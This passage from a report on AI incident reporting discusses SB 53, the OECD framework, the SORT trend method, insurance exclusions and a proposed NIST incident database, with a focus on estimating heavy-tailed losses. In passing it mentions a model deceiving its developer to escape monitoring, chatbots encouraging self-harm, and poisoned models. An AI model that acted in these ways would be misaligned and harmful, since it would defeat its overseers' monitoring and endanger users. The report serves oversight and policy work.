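DORA is a better model for measuring severity because its threshold for financial losses is low enough to produce many reports, and companies must combine incidents that share a root cause. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rules that require companies to report near misses in general. SB 53 comes closest, because developers must report if, outside a test, a model deceives them to escape monitoring and this makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

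These laws also require reports from companies that may not know the size of the harm. A developer can see that its model helped someone plan an attack, but the victims and their insurers see the losses. Gomez and colleagues argue for mandatory reporting because knowledge is divided in this way. This division is also a reason to give each incident a common reference number, so that an analyst can match the developer's account of the cause with the insurer's record of the cost.

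The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published a common framework for reporting AI incidents. Its definition of an incident covers actual harm of any size to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment. Shared definitions would make national records easier to combine. However, the framework does not oblige companies to report, so how much it helps in estimating the tail depends on whether the governments that adopt it make reports and loss estimates compulsory.

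### Estimating trends from public sources

The SORT framework from Mengesha and colleagues tries to get as much as possible from existing data. The analyst first writes a question that names the subjects at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count and the timeframe. For example, when US users seek support about suicide or self-harm, in how many conversations each year does a chatbot encourage it or fail to discourage it? The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and compares their growth. If harm grows faster than exposure, harm per use has risen.

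The evidence falls into four tiers. The best is direct measurement, such as official crash reports, followed by calculations from partial sources and then expert judgment. In the fourth tier, the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or experts cannot agree, so the analyst gives no estimate. By that rule, nobody should publish an average for financial harm in the AI Incident Tracker, because different interpretations of its top grade alone could change the average several thousandfold.

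The chatbot question shows how much a total can depend on a few entries. A search of the AI Incident Database found two matching incidents in 2024, with one harm each. For 2025, it found 12, with a combined total of between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Six of the 12 were individual cases and three were safety tests. Most of the total very probably came from the other three, which summarised broader problems and included a statement by OpenAI about its users.

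SORT estimates totals and trends, so it would not record the severity of each incident or produce a tail index. Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than absolute numbers because a constant reporting bias cancels out. The bias does cancel out, but a heavy tail can still create a trend by chance, as it did in the simulated data breaches. Under the power law in the opening example, about one year in five would have a total loss more than ten times the previous year's, even if nothing had changed. SORT's trends are therefore more reliable for counts of similar harms than for sums of money.

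### Insurance claims and a national database

Insurers could pool their claims, which record losses in dollars and often include later revisions. But with a $2 million policy limit, between 11% and 14% of the incidents in the opening example would reach the limit, and the payments would not show how far those losses exceeded it. The pool would also need to record an estimate of each full loss.

Insurance claims may also fail to identify losses as AI-related. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts more than 60 US insurance groups that have applied to exclude AI-related losses from their policies. One exclusion covers any "actual or alleged use" of AI. A client with such a policy has a strong reason not to mention AI in a claim, so even the claims that insurers pay could omit its role.

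CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents at NIST, the US standards agency, with two tracks. Companies could report routine incidents voluntarily, with their identities removed and some protection from enforcement. This is modeled on a reporting system that NASA has run for US aviation since 1976 and that receives tens of thousands of near-miss reports a year. A separate law would require companies to report severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure, and would protect the reports from use in lawsuits and from public records requests.

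The proposal is meant to supply data on the frequency and severity of losses, but it leaves the threshold for mandatory reports to Congress and does not specify how to record a loss. These details matter more for estimating the tail than the number of voluntary reports. Voluntary reporting would suit near misses and small incidents, but companies would probably withhold the costliest ones. If each tenfold increase in the size of a loss halved the chance that it was reported, a true tail index of 0.8 would look like 1.1, and analysts would wrongly conclude that the mean loss is finite.

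Legal protection should reduce this bias. Wei and Heim observe that few reporting systems both help an industry learn and punish those responsible, because the prospect of a fine discourages voluntary reports. They suggest that separate systems may work better, which supports the two-track design. The mandatory track would still need penalties for failing to report, or companies could decide that not reporting is safer.

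CSIS also argues that AI incidents need less secrecy than cyber incidents, since news that a chatbot invented a medical code does not help an attacker. That is reasonable for routine errors but less so for the tail, where a report might describe a poisoned model or a flaw that thousands of companies share. But if reports were completely anonymous, analysts could not remove duplicates, add later losses or identify a common supplier. NIST could solve this by keeping the identities in a separate, confidential file.

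Outside analysts would not need to see that file if NIST published the number of incidents in each tenfold range of losses. Those counts would retain about 65% to 90% of the file's information about a tail index between 0.5 and 1. A single $5 billion loss would still be easy to recognise, so NIST might have to combine several years of incidents before publishing the count for the highest range.
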